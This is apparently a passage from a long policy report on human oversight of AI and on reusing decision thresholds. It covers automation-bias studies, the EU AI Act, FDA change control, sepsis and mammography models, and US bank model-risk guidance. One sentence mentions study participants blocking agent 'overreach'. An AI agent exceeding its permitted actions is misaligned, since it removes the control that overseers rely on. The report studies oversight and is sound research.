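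Overload doesn't explain the difference, because people with standing rules answered fewer requests, an average of 10.9 compared with 18. The designs differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. But the result is a reason not to assume that copying a policy that tells a system to "ask a person" will protect anyone. Unlike a rule that forbids an action, such a policy depends on someone paying attention later.

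Human review also depends on how much effort it takes to correct an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A bank that lets staff approve a payment with one click but requires a form to reject it should expect staff to let more errors through.

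Better displays may not fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. With a detailed log of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that greatly affected the result. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly changed their accuracy. The display therefore reduced R but hardly changed m, and an organisation that judged it by its reviewers' confidence would have thought it had reduced both.

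Other evidence is more encouraging about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks like those in their own jobs, and where studies did find bias under those conditions, the evidence was much weaker. Pharmacists may do better than Yan's volunteers, but a hospital should test this, because thirteen studies with different tasks can't establish how many errors its own staff will miss.

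People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task in which AI advice sometimes contradicted their first answer. The rate of automation bias, measured as switching to a wrong answer, was 9.0% in the Academy sample and 3.9% in the public sample. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often. A policy aimed only at excessive trust could lead people to reject even more correct advice.

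Software may influence a reviewer's judgment even when it abstains. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that abstention reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. Perhaps some clinicians took the lack of a warning as reassurance. A hospital could reduce that risk by labelling abstentions "not assessed" instead of leaving the field blank.

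Reviewers may also misunderstand the job. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing the results. That may catch more errors, but checking then takes as much work as the original grading. Participants also discussed choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a good reason for an oversight policy to specify which cases people check.

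### Finding out what reviewers miss

The FSB suggests investigating reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends. This is worth doing, but the approval rate alone is hard to interpret. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of payments and a reviewer who never checks them approves 100%.

Planting known errors separates the two. Suppose the bank adds ten wrong payments a day to a queue of 500 and has its software cancel any that reviewers approve. If reviewers miss 50 of the 100 errors planted over ten days, the true value of m is probably between 0.4 and 0.6. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images, which also makes targets less rare. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who catch only obvious mistakes would otherwise look better than they are. In a hospital, a planted wrong dose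 that escaped cancellation could injure someone, so testing on past cases is safer.

Miss rates, like the software's own error rates, should be broken down by group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people made pretrial decisions with and without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, seeing the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions. Human review therefore may not correct an unequal pattern of errors.

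### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight of AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. It requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a company can't assume that a policy which complied in one domain will comply in another. The provider must build measures into the system, identify measures for the organisation using it to carry out, or both.

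The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables reviewers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

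Article 14 requires a person to approve each output only for remote biometric identification, such as picking people out of a crowd by their faces. At least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. But this requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exemption reflects the time and staff available more than the stakes.

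The article sets no maximum caseload and no limit on the share of errors that reviewers may miss. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, since someone can know about the bias and still approve a bad payment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have attended training, but only an experiment, such as one with planted errors, could show whether staff press the button when they should.

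These obligations are not yet in force. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products that already have EU safety rules.

### Regulators' doubts about a human in the loop

Some financial regulators think firms rely too much on checking individual outputs to manage the risks of generative AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a May 2026 article by Philip Alexander in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that regulators, including Bank of England officials, had warned that such checks are inadequate. The regulators wanted firms to assign responsibility for the whole process in which they use generative AI, as they would have done before the technology arrived.

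A month later, the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, made a similar point about agents in the speech *Agents of change* (2026), saying it was "unlikely to be realistic" to expect a person to check everything an agent does. For trading, Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop activity across a whole market if faulty models caused a crash. Firms at the Bank's roundtables in February had also said that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. The June minutes of the Bank's AI consortium, a group of outside experts, stress keeping agents' actions within clearly defined limits.

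High volumes strengthen these doubts. If agents took a million actions a day and each check lasted three minutes, the bank would need more than 8,000 reviewers. Limits on what an agent can spend or access work at any volume and aren't weakened by reviewer fatigue.

The argument is much weaker for a small number of irreversible decisions. A pharmacist who misses half the errors still saves the hospital £1,000 on a dose with 99% confidence. Yan's volunteers also blocked more overreach when they had to approve every action than when they set rules in advance. The FSB kept human oversight in its final report in October as one of twelve voluntary practices, which are listed in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). In its June consultation, the FSB had treated approval of every decision as one of several forms of oversight, and had called oversight meaningful only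 if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene".

Holding a manager responsible for the whole process has an advantage over relying on reviewers. The manager can hire more staff, lower the cap on payments or switch the software off, while a reviewer with 3,000 cases in the queue can only work faster. But the manager still needs people to examine individual cases, because without them the bank wouldn't know its error rate, and a customer whose payment it wrongly blocked would have nobody to appeal to.

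## What medical regulation requires when a tool moves

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical software for an intended use, which covers the condition it is meant to detect, the patients, the people who operate it and its role in a decision. The maker's evidence, including any for the cut-off, concerns that use, so a hospital can't assume that the authorisation extends to a different one.

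### What counts as a new use

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives hypothetical examples of changes that would require a new application. In one, a product checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its maker retrains it to detect collapsed lungs as well, and must apply again even though the product detects them just as accurately. This requirement is sensible because missing a collapsed lung does different harm from missing a misplaced tube, so the same accuracy may not be good enough for both.

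Another product helps primary-care staff assess skin lesions. A version for patients would need a new regulatory application, since patients are less likely to notice its mistakes. A bedside monitor that detects when patients become unstable would also need a new application before its maker could claim that it predicts instability. A cancer-imaging system would need one before it used data from patients outside its intended population.

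The evidence FDA requires for a medical device depends on the device's risk and on how new its use is. Most devices in class I, the lowest of three risk classes, need no application. Makers of class II devices usually file a "510(k)", in which they have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market with the same intended use. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no equivalent, its maker can use a route called De Novo. Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the maker has to show that the device itself is safe and effective. FDA says that test data should represent the intended patients and settings, be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.

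These rules bind makers more than doctors. US law generally leaves doctors free to use an authorised device outside its stated use, so authorisation for one use won't necessarily stop a hospital from using the software for another. Some software that advises clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a device.

### Changing a cut-off without a new application

A maker normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Moving a cut-off can easily have that effect, because it reduces either missed patients or false alarms while increasing the other. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for specific changes in advance. FDA reissued its guidance on these plans in August 2025, and makers can use the plans in all three application routes.

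The maker of a sepsis alarm could set the cut-off separately for each hospital as follows (the figures are invented).

1. The maker describes the change. The cut-off may move between 10 and 40, once a year, and a person must approve each move. Because the change varies by site, the plan also states which local conditions justify it.
2. The maker writes a protocol. This says which patients' records to use, how to decide who had sepsis, how to choose the cut-off and what result is acceptable, such as finding at least 80% of cases while flagging at most 10% of patients. It also covers monitoring and telling users about the change.
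3. The maker assesses the benefits and risks, such as the danger that a higher cut-off delays treatment, and explains how the protocol limits them.
4. FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. The maker follows the protocol at each hospital. If the new cut-off passes, the maker installs it, updates the labelling, informs the staff and keeps a record. It doesn't have to apply again.

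In FDA's example of a bedside monitor, the maker may retrain the software to reduce false alarms if its sensitivity (the share of true cases it finds) stays within a fixed margin of the original version's. If each update were instead compared with the previous one and allowed to lose two percentage points, five updates could lose ten points without any of them failing the test.

The plan has to keep the device within its intended use, and FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker must also follow the protocol exactly. In another of FDA's examples, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The company needs a new application even though the plan included the change. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application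 too. The guidance has a flowchart for deciding when one is necessary (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

A hospital can't use the plan to authorise its own changes, and a maker doesn't have to offer a plan. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes FDA's broader advice on managing AI devices throughout their lives. That advice was still a draft in May 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026). FDA has put the final version on its "B-list" of planned guidance.

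### The European counterpart

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually at least class IIa, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before it can carry the CE mark. The software is in class III if a wrong decision based on it could cause death or irreversible harm. Anyone who changes what the regulation calls the "intended purpose" of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A hospital that turned a screening tool into a diagnostic one could therefore have to meet those duties as well as choose a cut-off.

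Manufacturers generally need the notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. The EU AI Act has a provision closer to the US plan. If the provider planned a change in advance and the original assessment covered it, the change is not a "substantial modification" and does not trigger a new assessment under the Act. The UK's medicines and devices regulator and its US and Canadian counterparts published joint principles for change control plans in 2023.

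### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores patients' risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, which did not have FDA authorisation.

Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published an independent test of the model in 2021, using records of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At a cut-off of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, about 12% of which involved sepsis, and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It did flag 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, so it gave doctors some help.

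Epic's spokesperson told TechTarget that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model and had picked a cut-off that "casts a wide net". Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the cut-off was within Epic's recommended range. A low cut-off might explain the false alarms but not the missed cases, because a higher one would have missed at least as many. The lack of tuning is a better defence, though moving the cut-off can't help a hospital much if the model ranks patients this poorly.

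The two sides also disagreed about what counted as sepsis, much as different tax rules can treat the same receipts differently. Epic's definition relied on billing codes, and a member of the research team calls it imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

In later tests, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

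The timing of predictions also mattered. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients in which the model seemed accurate if the evaluation included predictions made after doctors had ordered tests or treatment, when they already suspected sepsis. Such a score might help track known cases, but an early warning has to come before doctors suspect sepsis.

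In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. For each health system, they found the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

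| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Cut-off that catches 60% | Flagged visits that involved sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 29 | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 37 | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 20% | 0.92 |

The new version was better than the old one at every site, but even after local tuning, the cut-offs ranged from 14 to 37. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's cut-off, and Emory would get more false alarms with Michigan's. The 60% target was only for comparing sites, so each hospital would still have to decide how many missed cases to accept.

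The table also leaves out some patients whom the alarm did not help. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Faster laboratory results might therefore help more than a new cut-off. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, according to Epic.

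### A scanner update in Scotland

Researchers in Aberdeen tested a breast-screening model called Mia on 55,916 mammograms taken between 2016 and 2019. Mia had a CE mark and ranked women very well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But the cut-off its maker had set in advance was unusable for this screening service, because it flagged 47.7% of the women, whereas the service had recalled 5.0% for further tests.

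The maker used a sample of 16,204 screens to choose a new cut-off. When the researchers applied it, they noticed that the monthly share of women flagged had jumped on four of the five scanners, from between 8% and 13% to between 24% and 39%. The jumps happened at different times, each coinciding with an update to the scanner's software. Mia itself had not changed, and the radiologist who read the images first recalled about as many women as before.

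The maker then set one cut-off for each version of the scanner software, 0.27 before the update and 0.43 after it. The maker needed 35 extra cancer cases because the sample had few from after the update. On the 45,444 screens outside the calibration sample, Mia flagged 13.0% of women with the new cut-offs, down from 48.3% with the original one. It found 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had detected, down from 298. The first radiologist had found 261.

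A rule triggered only by changes to the AI would not have applied to this failure, because the change was in another company's scanner. A change control plan could cover new scanner versions, but someone would have to notice the update and start the process.

Google's mammography software had a similar problem in the NHS. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the software compared well with the first radiologist on 115,973 past mammograms. When it then ran at 12 sites without affecting patients' care, the data differed enough from the earlier mammograms that the software needed a new cut-off.

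### One cut-off for a programme or several

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) compared a central cut-off with a separate one for each type of scanner. They ran a commercial model on 22,673 mammograms from six Swiss screening sites, which used three types of scanner. The central cut-off was 23 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Scanner | Its own cut-off | Women flagged: central → own | Cancers flagged: central → own |
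|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 37 | 23.5% → 12.9% | 67 → 65 of 74 |
| Philips | 16 | 5.0% → 8.4% | 23 → 27 of 35 |
| GE | 30 | 22.7% → 17.2% | 19 → 19 of 21 |
| All | – | 18.6% → 12.7% | 109 → 111 of 130 |

Separate cut-offs reduced the number of flagged women by almost a third. The two extra cancers could easily be due to chance, and the researchers chose and tested the cut-offs on the same images, which tends to make results look better than they are. Even with the Philips cut-off moved, the model flagged only 77% of cancers on those scanners, compared with 94% for the radiologists' usual process. Blum and colleagues suggest that some scanners may be unsuitable for the model, although it was licensed for all three.

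They also see practical reasons to prefer a single cut-off. Several cut-offs are harder to manage, and a radiologist who reads images from different scanners could misjudge a score of 20 if it is ordinary on one scanner and alarming on another. A screening programme could solve this by buying the same scanner for every site, or by rescaling each scanner's scores so that a given score means the same thing everywhere.

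*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) gives more support to central settings. This vendor-led study simulated AI as one of two readers and reported that it performed well across scanners and countries. A person still looked at every image, which may have hidden some of the variation.

Reusing a cut-off on a different scanner can do much more damage than the Swiss averages suggest. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms. Cut-offs chosen on GE images raised the false positive rate on Philips images by 63% to 442%. Cut-offs chosen on Philips images reduced the number of cancers found on GE images by 13% to 33%.

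Local data can be misleading too. When the sample combined women up to 55 with cancer and women over 55 without it, the resulting cut-offs raised false positives by 95% to 160% in the full population. A hospital that collects whatever cancer cases are easiest to find may do worse than one that uses a cut-off from a well-chosen national sample.

### Different jobs for the same model

A model may need different cut-offs for different uses, even on the same scanner. In screening, a false alarm usually means more tests for a healthy woman. If missing a cancer is as bad as 99 needless recalls, the treatment-threshold formula gives a cut-off of 1%, so anyone with at least a 1% chance of cancer should be recalled. In diagnosis, a positive result might lead to surgery. If a needless operation is a quarter as bad as a missed cancer, the formula gives a cut-off of 20%.

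Triage can mean deciding whose images a radiologist reads first. An error then causes a delay, and the department can set the cut-off by how many urgent cases it can handle. Triage can also mean deciding which images no radiologist needs to read. A cancer missed this way may go unnoticed until the patient has symptoms, so this use needs much stronger evidence, even though the disease is the same.

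*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* gives one model two cut-offs. The model alone classifies the images it is most confident are normal. It also acts as a safety net, warning radiologists about the most suspicious images in case they miss something. Radiologists decide the rest. The researchers simulated this with data from eight German screening sites. They assumed, optimistically, that radiologists always accept the safety net's warnings.

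A model can also be used after radiologists have recalled a woman. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* tested this on 2,257 examinations. About 12% of the suspicious areas were cancer, whereas fewer than 1% of women in ordinary screening have it. A seemingly very cautious cut-off of 1, on a scale from 0 to 95, would have prevented 30% of the needless recalls. But it would also have sent home some women whom radiologists had correctly recalled, reducing the share of cancers found from 96.7% to 91.1%.

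### Decision curve analysis

Clinicians need a way to compare cut-offs that miss different numbers of patients and raise different numbers of false alarms. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed decision curve analysis for this in 2006. It calculates the net benefit of each option:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t).

Here n is the number of patients and t is the chance of disease at which a clinician would just be willing to act. At a t of 1%, t/(1 − t) is 1/99, so 99 false positives cancel out one true positive. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of t, along with the net benefit of acting on everyone and on nobody. If a model outputs probabilities, its cut-off moves with t, so poor calibration lowers its curve.

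The table applies the method to the Aberdeen results. It multiplies net benefit by the 45,444 screens, so the figures are in cancers found, after subtracting the harm of needless recalls. It treats every flag as a recall, although other readers would usually look at the images first.

| Rule | 99 needless recalls as bad as one missed cancer (t = 1%) | 499 (t = 0.2%) | 999 (t = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
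| Mia, original cut-off | 80 | 255 | 276 |
| Mia, recalibrated | 220 | 266 | 271 |
| First radiologist | 239 | 257 | 259 |
| Recall everyone | −153 | 213 | 258 |
| Recall nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the first three rules has the best result in one column. Recalibration avoided about 16,000 false alarms but missed 21 more cancers, or 762 false alarms avoided for each additional cancer missed. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than 762 false alarms should prefer the original cut-off, even though it flagged nearly half the women. Most screening services couldn't use that cut-off, because they don't have enough radiologists.

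The comparison also understates Mia's performance. The recalibrated model flagged 47 women who were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds, but the comparison treats them as false alarms because it counts only cancers that screening detected. Counting them as correct would put the recalibrated model ahead of the first radiologist even in the 99 column, unless the radiologist had also flagged many of them.

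A decision curve makes explicit how a missed cancer is weighted against a false alarm, while other methods may hide that weighting. Blum and colleagues chose the cut-offs with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy women whom the model does not flag). In their data, finding one more cancer raises that sum as much as avoiding 173 false alarms. The figure is 158 for the Siemens scanners alone and 244 for GE. It is higher for GE only because cancer was rarer among the women scanned on those machines, not because anyone had decided that missing their cancers was worse.

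### Hospitals too small to validate

Small hospitals can reasonably object that they don't have enough cases or staff for all this. The Aberdeen calibration sample included 200 women with cancer. Screening found cancer in about eight women per 1,000, so a service would need to screen about 25,000 women to find that many. At 5,000 women a year, that would take five years, and a scanner update could make the results obsolete before the service finished. Larger hospitals often skip the work too. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them internally. Schurz and colleagues add that running a clinical trial for every combination of AI, scanner and setting isn't viable.

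Sharing data is one answer. Cossío, Schurz and colleagues (2023), in *VAI-B*, describe a Swedish platform for testing breast-imaging AI on mammograms from several centres. A small hospital could use a cut-off set with such a platform for its type of scanner and a similar group of women. This would deal with much of the variation in the Swiss and Swedish studies. Sharing data would work less well for sepsis, where results also depend on factors such as how quickly a hospital's laboratory processes blood.

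The maker could also do the work, under a change control plan or as a condition of the sale. It knows the software and can combine results from many customers, but it has an interest in finding that its product works. A hospital that relies on the maker should at least ask for results from similar hospitals, including the number of cases and the equipment used.

A hospital still needs a local check under either answer, but the check can be much smaller than a full validation. The hospital can run the software in the background and count how many patients it flags, which requires no diagnoses. In Aberdeen, for a scanner that handled 300 women a month, the software would have flagged between 25 and 40 of them before the update and at least 70 after it. That increase would have been enough reason to suspend the software and call the maker, but not enough information to choose a new cut-off.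 The count can't show how many cancers the software misses, so a hospital without better evidence should have its radiologists continue to read every image.

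## What bank regulation requires when a model is reused

US bank regulators look at how well a bank manages model risk, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" associated with models. Unlike FDA with medical software, they don't usually authorise a model for a particular use, so a bank can use its fraud model for a new purpose without applying for approval.

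### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known to bankers as SR 11-7. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had relied on models that underestimated how far different investments could fall together. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, partly blames the losses on a lack of independent challenge to those models. SR 11-7 counted misuse of a model as a source of risk, alongside errors in the model itself, and called for a review of every model at least once a year.

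SR 11-7 was officially only guidance, but examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That Act requires agencies to submit rules to Congress before they take effect, so the finding concerned the agencies' duties more than the banks'.

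On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. Failing to follow the new guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner who finds that a bank has reused a model without checking it therefore can't object just because the bank skipped a recommended step, but has to argue that skipping it led to one of these outcomes.

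### When a new use makes a model matter more

Under SR 26-2, the effort a bank puts into controlling a model should depend on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Purpose is the nature and importance of the model's job. The agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. They treat complexity and data quality separately, as part of a model's inherent risk, so a very simple model can still be material.

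Reuse can change either part of materiality, the exposure or the purpose. Suppose a bank tries out a credit model on $20 million of loans and then extends it to $2 billion. The purpose stays the same, but the exposure is 100 times as large. If the model underestimates the default rate by one percentage point, and the bank recovers nothing from defaulters, the unexpected loss rises from $200,000 to $20 million. The purpose changes if a model predicts which customers will respond to a savings offer, and the bank starts using its scores to set overdraft limits. Errors that had only wasted an email could then lead the bank to set the wrong limit for a customer.

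A bank may do little more than list a model it considers immaterial, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. That is reasonable for the savings model, as long as someone tells the people who keep the list about its reuse for overdrafts.

The agencies give only brief advice on using a model beyond its intended purpose. They warn that this adds uncertainty and risk, and that even an accurate model can carry high model risk if a bank misapplies it. They describe sound practice as "considering additional analysis" of the new use and its limitations, and reviewing the existing controls. A bank could therefore consider additional analysis and decide against it, but the maker of FDA's hypothetical feeding-tube detector can't skip the analysis when it adds detection of collapsed lungs.

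Other parts of the guidance are more useful to a bank that wants to do this well. Development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, which reviewers can compare with a proposed new use. Validation, which checks that a model works as expected and finds its limits, generally comes before the model's first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank can restrict the model or monitor it more closely until validation is done. A cautious bank would treat a new purpose as a first use. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which means review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. The manager who wants to reuse the savings model is unlikely to be independent enough to provide that review.

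The agencies also want banks to consider the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods. Reuse increases this risk. If a bank uses one model to block payments, flag money laundering and screen loan applicants, a fault in the model's data can disrupt all three jobs at once, and validating each use separately might not reveal this.

The guidance is weaker on harm to people outside the bank. Its examples of the harm model risk can cause are financial loss, errors in financial statements and flawed financial or risk-management decisions. Wrongly refusing 1,000 small loans might cost a large bank very little, so a bank that looked only at its own losses could rate the model as low risk. Other laws protect the applicants, but a materiality rating won't necessarily reflect those laws.

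### Models that a bank buys

Banks often buy models, and the vendor may keep the code, data or method secret. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say the same principles still apply. Someone inside or outside the bank should validate the product, and the bank should understand its design, the data behind it and how well it performs. The bank should also keep comparing the model's output with actual outcomes.

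The agencies include "parameter values" among the products banks buy, which seems to cover a vendor's default cut-off. A bank that accepts a default of 80 because other customers use it has reused a threshold, even if it has never used the software before. If the vendor won't reveal how it chose 80, the bank can still test the number on its own past cases, since the test needs only the scores and the outcomes.

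### Banks and systems outside the guidance

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It can also apply to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. Most US banks are far below $30 billion, and many answer to state regulators, who supervise about 79% of the country's banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September 2026 the state regulators' umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners. A risk tier groups uses that get the same controls because their possible harm is similar.

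SR 26-2 also does not treat simple arithmetic or fixed rules as models when they have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The rule "Hold any transfer above $10,000 to a new recipient" would probably not count as a model, even though $10,000 may be a poor choice of threshold for a branch whose customers are mostly businesses.

The most controversial omission from SR 26-2 is generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave each bank to determine the controls for these systems through its existing risk management. SR 26-2 covers a conventional statistical model that scores payments for fraud, but not a language model that does the same job by reading the payment messages.

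The American Banker piece accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models but objects to removing it without a replacement. It warns that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges them. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, similarly argues that banks must still address the risks, even if the technology is changing too quickly for definitive guidance. There is a good case for waiting, because detailed rules written for the chatbots of 2024 would have been a poor fit for the agents of 2026. But banks were already deploying these systems, and the agencies had offered only a plan to ask for information.

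### The OCC's examiner framework

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term is therefore not limited to systems that are cleverer than people, and could include a spreadsheet add-in that drafts emails.

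The framework covers uses including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. Like SR 26-2, it creates no enforceable standards. Banks don't have to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so bad loans made by an AI system count as credit risk, as they would if a loan officer had made them.

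The OCC's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure or misuse grow. Uses with greater consequences may call for less autonomy for the AI, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

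For example, suppose the simple agent makes 10,000 payments a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong, at $2,000 each, for a total of $20,000 a day. The drafting model gets 5% of its 200 daily drafts wrong, which is 50 times the error rate, but staff catch nine of the ten bad drafts, and the one they miss costs $100.

The OCC's framework includes an illustrative method for placing uses in risk tiers. A use's tier may depend on its potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than on technical sophistication. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists more detailed factors, including reversibility, the effect on customers, the sensitivity of the data, what the system is allowed to do and which other systems depend on it. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again after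 a material change.

For example, a bank might have a language model that drafts replies to complaints and then let it pay refunds of up to $500.

| Factor | Drafting replies | Paying refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | Staff rewrite a letter | The bank loses money, or a customer goes without it |
| Reversibility | Staff discard the draft | The bank has to recover the payment |
| Autonomy | A person sends every letter | The system acts alone |
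| Permissions | Reading complaints | Reading complaints and moving money |
| Human oversight | Approval of each letter | Monitoring, with power to stop payments |

The model is the same and may be just as accurate, but every factor in the table supports a higher tier for refunds. A bank that assigned a tier to the model, rather than to each use, would miss this. The EU AI Act also regulates systems largely according to how people use them.

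The OCC suggests that a bank document what a system is and isn't for, what data it can access, what it may do, and when a person must review or suspend it. Someone proposing to reuse a threshold could then see what use it was set for. Alexander Boyd, a lawyer at Polsinelli, gives banks similar advice in PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026), especially for agents that can change account records or carry out transactions.

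The framework leaves a lot to judgement. It doesn't specify how to weigh reversibility against autonomy, so two examiners could reasonably place the same use in different tiers. Its controls include human approval and monitoring, despite some regulators' doubts about keeping a human in the loop. A tier can determine how much evidence and oversight a use needs, but it can't determine the cut-off, because two uses in the same tier may need very different ones.

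### One anomaly score, three decisions

Suppose a US bank built a model to block fraudulent card payments. The model gives each customer a score from 0 to 100 for how unusual their recent activity is. The bank now also wants to use the score to open money-laundering alerts and refuse loans. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Block a card payment | Open a laundering alert | Refuse a loan |
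|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank is looking for | Fraud | Activity it must report | Failure to repay |
| Cases scoring 95 that have it | 20% | 3% | 6% |
| Cost of a false positive | $10 | $50 | $500 |
| Cost of a false negative | $90 | $5,000 | $4,500 |
| Chance above which to act | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Best decision at a score of 95 | Block | Open an alert | Lend |

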